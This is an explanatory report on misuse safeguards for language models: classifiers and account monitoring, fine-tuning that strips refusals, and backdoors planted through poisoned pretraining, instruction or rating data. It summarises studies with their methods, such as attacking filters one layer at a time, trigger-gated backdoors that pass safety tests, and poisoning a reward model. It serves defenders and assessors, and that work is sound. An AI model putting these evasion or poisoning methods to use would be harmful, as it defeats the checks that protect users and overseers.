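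An attacker can also deliberately make failures less independent. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, mentions tests in which layered protections collapsed when attackers wrote prompts aimed at each filter in turn. If two independent layers each miss 5% of attempts, an attacker who must beat both at once needs about 400 attempts on average. One who can tell which layer blocked the request, work on each separately and then combine the results might need about 20 attempts for each. The true total will be higher because the two tricks may interfere with each other, but it could be nearer 40 than 400.

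Error messages affect security. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's API, the customer gets a label identifying that classifier. An attacker would also learn from the label which layer to work on next. A developer can keep some of the benefit for honest customers by giving the label only to verified accounts, though that means more paperwork for small customers.

### One real attack among thousands of flags

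Even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 10 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones:

malicious requests flagged = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

harmless requests flagged = 0.005 × 999,990 ≈ 5,000

Only about one flag in 530 is real. Catching every malicious request would barely change this, since only 10 of about 5,010 flags would be real. Reducing false positives helps much more. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system refused, there would be about 500 false flags a day and one flag in 54 would be real.

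The response to a flag should be mild, because it will also affect the hundreds of people who did nothing wrong. With that many false positives, refusing one answer may be acceptable, but banning the user is not. OpenAI writes that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and admits that they cause friction for benign users. In ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, these users can easily retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, though this doesn't help if the task needs the stronger one.

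An average false-positive rate also hides differences between users. Chemists set off a chemical-weapons classifier more often than cooks do, and a security engineer may set off a cyber classifier several times a day. A buyer should measure false positives on its own staff's requests, because the safeguards could block 3% of a laboratory's routine questions even though the average across all the developer's customers is 0.05%.

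### Watching accounts over time

Several flags from one account can be strong evidence, even though a single flag is weak evidence. Suppose the million requests in the example come from 50,000 accounts that send 20 each, and all 10 malicious requests come from one account. If the developer reviews only accounts with at least three flags in a day, the review will almost certainly include the malicious account. If false flags fall at random, it will also include only about seven innocent accounts. One reviewer can check about eight accounts a day carefully, but nobody could do the same for 5,000 separate flags.

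False flags are not random. A toxicology lecturer who sets off the classifier once will probably do so again for the same innocent reason, and will appear on the list far more often than calculated here. Reviewers need enough context to recognise such users, and the users need a way to appeal.

Monitoring can also catch a harmful project that a user has split into innocent-looking steps, but it works best when all the steps run through one account. Someone who opens many accounts or uses stolen ones leaves only some of the steps in each.

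A developer must keep conversations to compare them over time, which is why Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. A longer period would catch slower attackers but expose more confidential text in a breach. However good the safeguards are, a law firm or hospital may be barred by its duties to clients from using a model with such a policy. Before signing, it should ask how long the developer keeps prompts, whether flagged ones are kept longer, and who can read them. A developer could delete the text and store only the classifier's scores, but reviewers couldn't tell from the scores whether someone asked about poisons to teach a class or to harm someone.

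### Keeping some functions for vetted users

If developers can't make a safeguard strong enough, they can restrict who gets the function. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that Anthropic limited the first release of Claude Mythos to a small number of organisations because the model found software flaws so quickly. OpenAI later said it would share similar technology only with a limited group of partners, according to the same article.

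GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its internal framework. In December 2026 AISI published tests of Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with modern defences. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on 11, with an infrastructure fault ending the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

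The institute ran these tests with the cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do without those limits rather than what the public can do with the product. The results also overstate the danger somewhat, because the simulated network had no security team to notice the intrusion and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers intended.

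RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra зламала найскладніший кібертест британського уряду* reports that, according to OpenAI, the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra launched with stricter safeguards for higher-risk cyber tasks and additional checks on users who want wider access. This follows OpenAI's plan for GPT-5.6 to reserve the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders.

Access limits hurt defenders whom OpenAI has not vetted. A large bank can pass an identity check and wait for approval. A freelance tester, a student or the only IT person at a small charity may have no credentials that a developer recognises, so they get a weaker tool for the same work that a criminal might do with a stolen account. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gives defenders a head start that may shrink as models improve. Legitimate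 defenders lose some of that head start while they wait for access.

An account with vetted access is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, so a company that has such an account should limit it to named staff, require strong login checks and keep its own record of their prompts.

Restrictions can only slow the spread of a dangerous ability, because other developers will eventually reach it. AISI calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can repair systems before the ability becomes cheap and widely available. Its trends report put open models four to eight months behind proprietary ones. If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match Astra's cyber abilities by mid-2027, and vetting users would no longer limit who has access to them.

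## Deciding whether customers may fine-tune the model

Classifiers, account monitoring and vetting are safeguards around a fixed model, but a fine-tuning service lets customers change the model itself. The customer uploads example conversations, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the API. The customer's examples affect the copy's weights, although the weights never leave the developer's servers.

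This gives an outsider more power than a chat window does, because a customer who has trained the refusals away needs no jailbreak and can simply ask. Fine-tuning looks for the change Δ to the weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(Δ) = −Σ ln p(a(i) | u(i); θ + Δ)

Here u(i) is the input in the customer's example i, a(i) is the answer the customer wants, and p is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives that answer. The sum covers only the customer's examples and includes no penalty for losing refusals, so refusals remain only if the training happens not to change them. They are also easy to disturb, because refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

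### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

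Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. Ten examples also raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, in five updates to its weights. With 100 examples, the rates were 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama. OpenAI's checks on training data did not stop any of the GPT-3.5 Turbo jobs. The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publishing them.

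Harmless data weakened refusals too, though less. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Another such set, Dolly, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%. More aggressive training settings generally weakened refusals more. Refusals were consistently weaker on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful works against training it to refuse, but they did not settle which. A shop that tunes a chatbot on its own polite customer e-mails could therefore unintentionally make it more likely to help a fraudster.

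Two months later FAR.AI tested OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT-4. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*, report that fine-tuning on 15 harmful or 100 harmless examples could remove core safeguards. After two rounds of tuning on harmless data, one model answered 81% of the harmful requests they tried, though they sometimes had to reword the prompts. The exact figure is unreliable because of weaknesses in AdvBench, the source of the requests.

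They also showed how a tuned model can harm the people who use it. One model, tuned on 35 examples, inserted a link chosen by the attacker into its code for two of three test questions. This shows that the method can work, but three questions are too few to estimate how often. Another model gave the correct e-mail address for at least 10 of 20 AI researchers, none of whom appeared in its tuning examples. Tuning can therefore make a model reveal personal data that it memorised in pretraining.

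These models are now history. In OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of both.

### Three commercial services in 2025

By 2025 some providers had put checks on their fine-tuning services. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), another FAR.AI project, tested OpenAI's service, Google's Vertex AI, and Amazon Bedrock, where customers could tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Only OpenAI and Bedrock screened the training data. On all three, fine-tuning that made a model more open to jailbreaks removed nearly all of its refusals. The tuned models scored 0.8 or more on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1, while several strong jailbreak prompts used without tuning stayed below 0.6.

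A job on these services cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. That is far more than the 20 cents it cost in 2023, but still a trivial amount for a criminal.

In several cases, newer models were easier to change than older ones. Three of the four OpenAI models the researchers checked kept their scores on a general knowledge test after tuning, while GPT-4.1 mini lost some ability. The harmful requests were all single questions, and the judge scored how specific and convincing an answer was without checking whether it was correct. The results are strong evidence that the tuned models would try to help with almost anything, but much weaker evidence that the help was good.

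### Who may tune, and which model

A provider first decides whether to offer fine-tuning at all. Murphy and colleagues recommend that companies test a model's dangerous abilities before opening it to fine-tuning, on the assumption that every safeguard will fail. Developers who already build "helpful-only" versions of their models can do this with little extra work. The evidence on the later checks is too poor to justify relying on them if the unrestricted model could seriously help someone build a weapon.

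Some providers have limited the risk by offering fine-tuning only for weaker models. Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) compares eight developers as of November 2025. Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, and OpenAI only for its GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, when their leading models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time.

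OpenAI has since begun to close its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their tuned versions will shut down on 14 January. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so the closure is not evidence that the company found the risk unmanageable. Managed tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Bedrock was still available after the May announcement, according to the software company Tessl (2026).

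A provider can also restrict fine-tuning to organisations it has identified. None of these studies measured how much that helps. The restriction should deter people who fear being traced, but it does little against a stolen account and nothing against an honest customer whose harmless data weakens the model's refusals.

### Screening the training data

Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through three moderation tools. OpenAI's tool flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. The other two flagged between 4% and 27%. The screening built into OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged none, perhaps because OpenAI had set it to flag cautiously so that it wouldn't block honest customers. GPT-4, which the researchers used as a judge, flagged all 100, so better screening was already possible in 2023.

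Better screening would not have been enough, though. The researchers also wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, and none of the screening tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged them. After fine-tuning on those ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. Ordinary datasets like Alpaca contain no harmful content for a filter to catch.

The 2025 screening missed harmful examples when they made up a small share of an otherwise harmless set. It still limited how much harmful data got in, but whether that matters depends on the model. Murphy and colleagues compared training on a small share of harmful data with training on entirely harmful data for two Gemini models. The entirely harmful set raised harmfulness by about 50 percentage points more than the small share did in Gemini 1.5 Flash, but by only 10 to 20 points more in Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the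 small share had already caused most of the increase. A provider should therefore set its screening separately for each model it offers. Stricter screening can also reject harmless data, as when Bedrock's flagged a collection of text from books that the researchers were using as harmless material. Screening also requires the provider to inspect the data, which a hospital or a law firm may not be free to allow.

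*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) goes beyond filtering and uses an AI agent to audit tuning jobs. Its best version caught 56.2% of adversarial jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, and it could detect some attacks that hide harmful content in a cipher. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs a month and ten were malicious, the agent would catch five or six of them and flag about 100 honest ones. A small team could review that many by hand, whereas a chat classifier can produce thousands of flags a day. But an attacker who submitted one job from each of three accounts would get at least one through about 82% of the time (1 − 0.562^3), assuming each job's chance of detection is independent. The agent also had trouble detecting harmless data that slightly weakens refusals.

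Since screening can't catch that kind of damage, a provider can try to repair it by adding its own safety examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, to every customer's data. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Customer's data | Harmfulness rate before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with safety examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% (100 added) |
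| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% (10 added) |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 22.1% (1,000 added) |

The safety examples helped in every case, but no model became as safe as it had been before fine-tuning. They helped least with Alpaca, the only dataset here that an honest business might use. Adding 500 examples instead of 1,000 gave 19.7%, so adding more may not fully restore safety. Qi and colleagues did not measure how much the added examples reduced performance on the customer's own task.

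### Testing the tuned model

Providers also test the tuned model before the customer can use it. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Azure service screened the training data, then held simulated conversations with the tuned model, and withheld models that produced harmful content too often. The categories it listed were violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. A model could pass on all four and still have become more willing to write malware or plan a fraud, two of the subjects on which safeguards weakened most in the 2023 experiments. OpenAI says on its documentation page *Safety checks* that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

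A test can miss behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test instructions without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% with it. A provider that tested only without the trigger would probably have approved the model. The customer could also be a victim, if an outsider had supplied the training examples.

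Safety test results for a fine-tuned model may not be stable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines whether the safety scores of 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models stay consistent under changes that should make no difference, such as a new random seed. A single test may give a misleading score by chance, so the provider should repeat it, and test again whenever the customer retrains the model.

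Honest customers can encounter the same instability. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer wrote that a GPT-4.1 mini model tuned to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety check, although an earlier model tuned with the same data and settings had passed. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and that the customer might have to wait a day or two. A business with a launch date should allow for such delays.

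Tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests more often, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The test after tuning should therefore include ordinary questions from the customer's own work.

### Classifiers around a tuned model

Fine-tuning can't remove a classifier that runs on the provider's servers as a separate model. This makes classifiers the most promising safeguard for a fine-tuned model, but there is little direct evidence of how well they work with one. Anthropic tested its classifiers with a model that was still trained to refuse harmful requests. A fine-tuned model may no longer refuse them, so the provider should also test the classifiers with a version that refuses nothing.

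Classifiers also cover only certain subjects. If a provider filters for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, the model's refusals are the main protection against fraud and harassment, and tuning may remove them. A classifier can learn to block prompts that ask for an answer in cipher, but a tuned model may have learned the cipher in training and can use it without being asked. Monitors that read the model's activations take little compute, but they may become less accurate because tuning changes the weights that produce those activations. This is an inference, and a provider could check it by running the monitor on a few tuned models before relying on it.

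Li and colleagues found in experiments on open models that a defence applied at one stage of tuning rarely stopped attacks made at another. Screening the data and testing the tuned model at the end do not replace each other.

### When anyone can download the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, none of these checks apply. Murphy and colleagues needed 15 minutes on average to tune an open model, and as few as ten harmful examples removed nearly all of its refusals. FAR.AI's interim report on this work, *Illusory Safety* (2025), says the team removed the safeguards from DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of early 2025, without making its answers worse.

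Seven of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had released the weights of at least one model, and Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released those of their leading models. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards (refusals that survive further training) on any of the released models. Researchers have proposed many ways to build such refusals, but a 2025 review by Murphy and colleagues found none that had been shown to be robust.

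The remaining safeguards are those the developer applies before release. It can keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which Qi and colleagues expect to reduce harmful behaviour but not rule it out. It can also test what the model does without refusals and, depending on the results, release a weaker model or none. A licence can require anyone who fine-tunes the model to test it for safety, which may influence companies but won't stop a criminal.

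In a policy brief, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argues that a closed model with a tuning service is much closer in risk to an open model than the word "closed" suggests. The evidence on refusals supports this, but the brief draws on the same GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama experiments, so it adds no independent support. After a customer tunes a closed model, the provider can still monitor how people use it, add a classifier later, or switch the model off, as OpenAI is doing, whereas nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

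### Decisions for a provider and for a business customer

A provider can work through these questions in order and stop at the first one it can't answer satisfactorily.

| Question for the provider | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| With no refusals at all, could this model give serious help with a weapon or a major cyberattack? | Don't offer tuning to the public; offer a weaker model | Continue |
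| Do you know who each customer is? | Continue, and keep records of each job | Verify customers first |
| Does your screening catch disguised and diluted harmful data in your own trials? | Screen every job and have people review the flags | Add an audit of the whole job, and rely more on the later checks |
| Does the tuned model still refuse in every category of harm, over repeated tests, and still answer harmless questions? | Continue | Retrain with safety examples added, then test again |
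| Do your classifiers hold up around a version that refuses nothing? | Release it and monitor the account | Hold the model back, or restrict it to staff who review every answer |

A business customer has less control but can often avoid the problem by putting clear instructions and a few examples in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

| Situation of the business | Decision |
|---|---|
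| Instructions and examples in the prompt already do the job well enough | Don't tune |
| Employees use the tuned model for a narrow task and check its output | Tune, and run the same safety tests before and after |
| The public will use the tuned model | Tune only with safety examples added and filters on inputs and outputs; test fraud and malware as well as offensive text |
| The training data includes customer records | Remove the records first, since the model may repeat them |
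| The provider will not let you test the tuned model, or can't say which classifiers cover it | Use the untuned model |
| The provider has announced the end of the service or of the base model | Budget for moving to a new model, and repeat every test on it |
| You plan to tune a downloaded model yourself | Do everything in the provider's table that applies, because nobody else will |

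## Finding where a backdoor can enter training

A backdoor in the developer's own training data gets into every copy of the model, while one that a customer adds through fine-tuning is only in that customer's copy. An assessor can judge the danger by asking who could tamper with the training material at each stage.

Outsiders supply some of the material at every stage of training, from web pages to raters' choices, and developers sometimes train on their users' prompts. A company that downloads a ready-made component, such as a reward model, also has to trust whoever trained it. Researchers have simulated attacks at all of these points. Some gave the attacker control of the whole training process and others gave control of only a few dozen examples, so it is hard to interpret a success rate without knowing what access the attacker had.

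### A reward model with a hidden rule

Shi, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the most control in *BadGPT*, a 2023 poster at the NDSS security conference. They planted a backdoor in a reward model and used RLHF to pass it on to a language model. This can work because nobody checks each of the reward model's scores during RLHF.

Shi and colleagues used 50,000 IMDB film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and treated the labels as human preferences. The language model was GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and the reward model that scored its answers was DistilBERT, a small model that reads text. They poisoned 10% of the reward model's data, so that it learned to give high scores to wrong answers when the prompt contained a short meaningless word. They then put the same word into prompts while training GPT-2, which learned to answer those prompts wrongly because the reward model gave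 wrong answers high scores.

| Model | Accuracy on clean reviews, no attack | Accuracy on clean reviews, after the attack | Attack success rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (DistilBERT) | 92.72% | 92.47% | 97.23% |
| Language model (GPT-2) | 93.76% | 92.64% | 98.37% |

The attack lowered the reward model's accuracy on ordinary reviews by a quarter of a percentage point, and GPT-2's by just over one point. Both models would have seemed sound to a tester who didn't know the trigger. GPT-2 classed a review that called a film idiotic as negative, but it answered "positive" when the question contained the trigger.

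These results are weak evidence about ChatGPT. The attacker publishes a model, falsely claims that it uses the same method as ChatGPT, and controls all of its training. To harm ChatGPT in this way, an outsider would have to get OpenAI to adopt a tampered reward model or break into OpenAI's training process. The test was also small. GPT-2 only had to choose between two labels, and the test did not try to make it stop refusing requests. The poster covers one dataset, one trigger and one poisoning rate, and tests on larger models were still only planned.

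The risk is greater for a company that trains its own chat model with a reward model from a public website. The company would find at most a stray word in the training prompts, because the faulty scoring comes from the reward model's weights.

### Poisoned instruction data

An attacker who can only contribute examples has much less power, but three studies from 2023 found that this can be enough.

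Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, assumed an attacker who slips 50 to 500 examples into a much larger collection and never touches the model. They trained open models on about 5,000 examples from ten tasks that involved judging tone, such as whether a review was favourable or a comment abusive. Of these examples, 100 (about 2%) were hostile sentences that mentioned a chosen name and were labelled "positive". On 13 tasks it had not trained on, the poisoned model misjudged 92.8% of hostile texts containing the name, while its accuracy on other texts stayed the same. A website that used such a model to find abusive posts would miss most of those that mentioned the name.

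Someone checking the data might notice hostile sentences with positive labels, so Wan and colleagues also tried examples with correct labels. One hundred of these caused errors on 55.6% of the texts, and 400 caused errors on 77.6%. Checking labels therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

They also poisoned a broader collection of tasks to make models fail at any task that included the name. The models' answers then averaged two characters, compared with 28 for the correct answers. Larger models were easier to poison in the experiment on tone, where a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many errors as one with 770 million. In the broader experiment, the largest model, with 11 billion weights, resisted poisoning somewhat better than the smallest. An assessor shouldn't assume that a larger model is either safer or more vulnerable.

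Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, studied an even more limited attacker, who rewrites some of the instructions in the training data but leaves the texts and labels alone. Many training collections pair each text with an instruction written by a volunteer or paid worker, such as a question about whether a review is positive. With about 1% of the examples poisoned, about 1,000 tokens in total, the strongest version of the attack made models give the attacker's chosen answer on 88% to 99% of test inputs, depending on the dataset. The best attack that altered the texts instead averaged 46%. The researchers suspect that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the text that follows.

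In this attack the rewritten instruction is itself the trigger, so the attacker must later get it into the prompt. An attacker who uses the model directly can do this easily, but one targeting another user might, for example, have to publish the instruction as a recommended prompt. The main tests were also limited to tasks with a fixed set of answers.

In the third study the trigger was a topic, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after training. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made a model behave as if a hidden instruction followed every question on one topic. Their attacker either publishes a dataset that a developer adopts, or works for the developer as an annotator, a person who writes or labels training examples. The researchers took Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instruction examples that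 Qi and colleagues also used to tune models, and replaced some of the examples with ones that gave slanted answers about a politician. The table gives the share of negative answers to new questions about three topics, with a separate model for each topic.

| Topic | No poisoning | 520 poisoned examples (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| A politician | 0% | 44.5% |
| An AI company | 6% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% |

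With only 52 examples, or 0.1% of the data, the share for the politician still reached 40%. Answers to unrelated questions were about as good as before. GPT-4, acting as judge, lowered its quality score for answers about the politician from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10, but Yan and colleagues found the slant hard to recognise from reading the answers without consulting other sources. They use the term "backdoor" loosely, since this is strictly targeted poisoning. The victims are ordinary users asking ordinary questions, and the attacker doesn't have to trick them into typing anything unusual.

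These models are all old, but newer ones are still vulnerable to poisoned examples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The poisoned examples trained the models to include a chosen name, year, animal or place in one kind of writing, such as poems. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. The average success rate over all versions was 38.8%, and success fell as the texts got longer. The planted words appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks, and scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests changed by about one point. A business that fine-tunes a model on a small dataset collected from public websites is exposed to much the same attack.

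### Dishonest raters

In RLHF, a dishonest rater can't write the model's answers, only compare them. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a rater who also writes the prompts, as raters did for a public dataset of Anthropic's. This rater writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to them, and marks the more harmful of the two answers as the better one. The attack tries to make the reward model follow two rules at once:

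r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + trigger, safe) < r(p + trigger, harmful)

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer to the prompt p. Honest raters teach the first rule. The second doesn't contradict their ratings, because their prompts don't contain the trigger. This probably explains why the reward model stayed accurate on clean prompts even when Rando and Tramèr poisoned 10% of the data.

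The researchers simulated the attack by altering part of Anthropic's dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, then measured how often the reward model scored the safer answer higher. When the trigger was present, poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, reduced this figure from 75% to 44%, and poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. Picking conversations at random worked about as well as picking the most harmful ones, so the attacker needed no special skill in choosing what to poison. All seven trigger strings they tried worked.

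Changing the chat model itself took far more poisoned data. For models of up to 13 billion weights, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, for the backdoor to survive both stages of RLHF. Anyone who knew the trigger word could then have used it as a universal jailbreak, because it worked on harmful requests of any kind, including ones that did not appear in the poisoned data. Less poisoned data was enough when the attacker targeted a single topic or when training ran longer.

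The second stage is harder to poison because the attacker no longer controls the answers. A harmful answer can earn a high score only if the chat model happens to produce one. The attacker can still influence this stage through prompts, and Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the raters' prompts. If the developer wrote new prompts instead, they would lack the trigger, and the 5% figure would no longer apply.

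A single rater could plausibly supply 212 comparisons. But if 200 people split the work equally, supplying 2,100 would take ten of them acting together, or one person with ten accounts.

### Why 250 documents may be enough

Pretraining draws on the least restricted data, but the amount of text seemed to give some protection. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

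Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The team, which included members of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

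The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, the team used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(t))

Here n is the number of tokens and p(t) is the probability that a model gives to token t. If every token in a text were chosen from 50 equally likely ones, the text would have a perplexity of 50. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, because the text had visibly degraded by then.

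With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at all four sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the fraction was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000. The next table gives the same calculation for each size.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
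|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was just as easy to poison. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. Another likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so no amount of it trains the model to respond differently to the trigger.

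The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In another test, the team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A lower learning rate, which means smaller changes to the weights at each step, raised the number needed.

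Mixing Yan and colleagues' 52 examples, which made up 0.1% of a dataset, into ten times as much clean data might therefore give a developer little protection. For human feedback, it is unclear whether an attacker would need 5% of a much larger dataset or the same 2,100 comparisons, because Rando and Tramèr reported shares of only one dataset.

The finding has limits. It covers gibberish and a change of language, which are simple behaviours that a model can show straight after pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals is harder to study at that point, because a newly pretrained model does not yet refuse requests. More elaborate behaviour, such as inserting subtle flaws into code, may need more documents. The largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models probably have. The team also put its documents straight into the training data, so they did not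 have to pass any filter.

How well such a backdoor survives later training is largely unknown. Souly and colleagues did not put the models poisoned with 250 documents through instruction tuning and RLHF. They tested survival on the German backdoor, using simulated safety training that taught the models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, this reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it took at least 100 such examples to cut the rate below 30%, and it did not reach zero. This training directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could do only by luck. They also cite earlier work in which some backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models, and acknowledge that they have not shown an attack that works from start to finish.

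### Which routes are realistic

Li and colleagues note that studies of attacks on fine-tuning most often assume an attacker who can add training examples but can't change the weights. That assumption is reasonable, but adding examples to a developer's data is much easier at some stages than others. The table ranks the routes for attacking a large developer from easiest access to hardest.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Amount used in the experiments | Main check |
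|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Web text for pretraining | Pages, or edits to other people's pages, that a crawler collects | 250 documents, for gibberish | Origin of data, deduplication, filtering |
| 2. Public instruction data | An account on a site that shares datasets, and a developer who uses what is there | 52 to 520 examples, for slanted or wrong answers | Origin of data, filtering |
| 3. Paid writing and rating | A job with the developer or its contractor | 212 comparisons to corrupt the reward model, about 2,100 to reach the chat model | Vetting of annotators |
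| 4. A trained part, such as a reward model | Control of how the part is trained | 10% of the reward model's data | Training it in-house, or verifying the publisher |

The routes are ordered by how easily an attacker could get in, so the first isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Someone who posts web pages needs nobody's permission, but can't know which pages the developer will keep, and the backdoor has to last through every later stage of training. A dishonest rater has to get hired and may leave a name and bank details on record, but works on the stage that shapes refusals.

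For a small company that builds on downloaded parts, the fourth route is the main concern, because anyone can upload a poisoned model and wait for people to download it. Attackers can also poison smaller parts. Li and colleagues describe attackers who publish a poisoned adapter, a small file of weight changes that people download and merge into their own model. The attack in BadGPT is a more realistic threat to such a company than to OpenAI.

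### Knowing where data came from

The first step is to establish what the data is and who supplied it. A developer can record the source, publisher and date of every file, along with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the recorded one. The hash doesn't help if the file was already poisoned when it was published.

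Well-known sources can be unsafe too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% would be about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times the amount that backdoored the largest model. Developers could reduce the risk by leaving out very recent edits, so that Wikipedia's editors have time to undo bad ones.

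Public instruction sets deserve more suspicion than their size suggests, because a developer may add thousands of examples from one unknown publisher at once. A team could read a few hundred of them and compare the answers about different people, companies or products. Slanted answers like those in Yan and colleagues' study are easier to spot side by side than one at a time.

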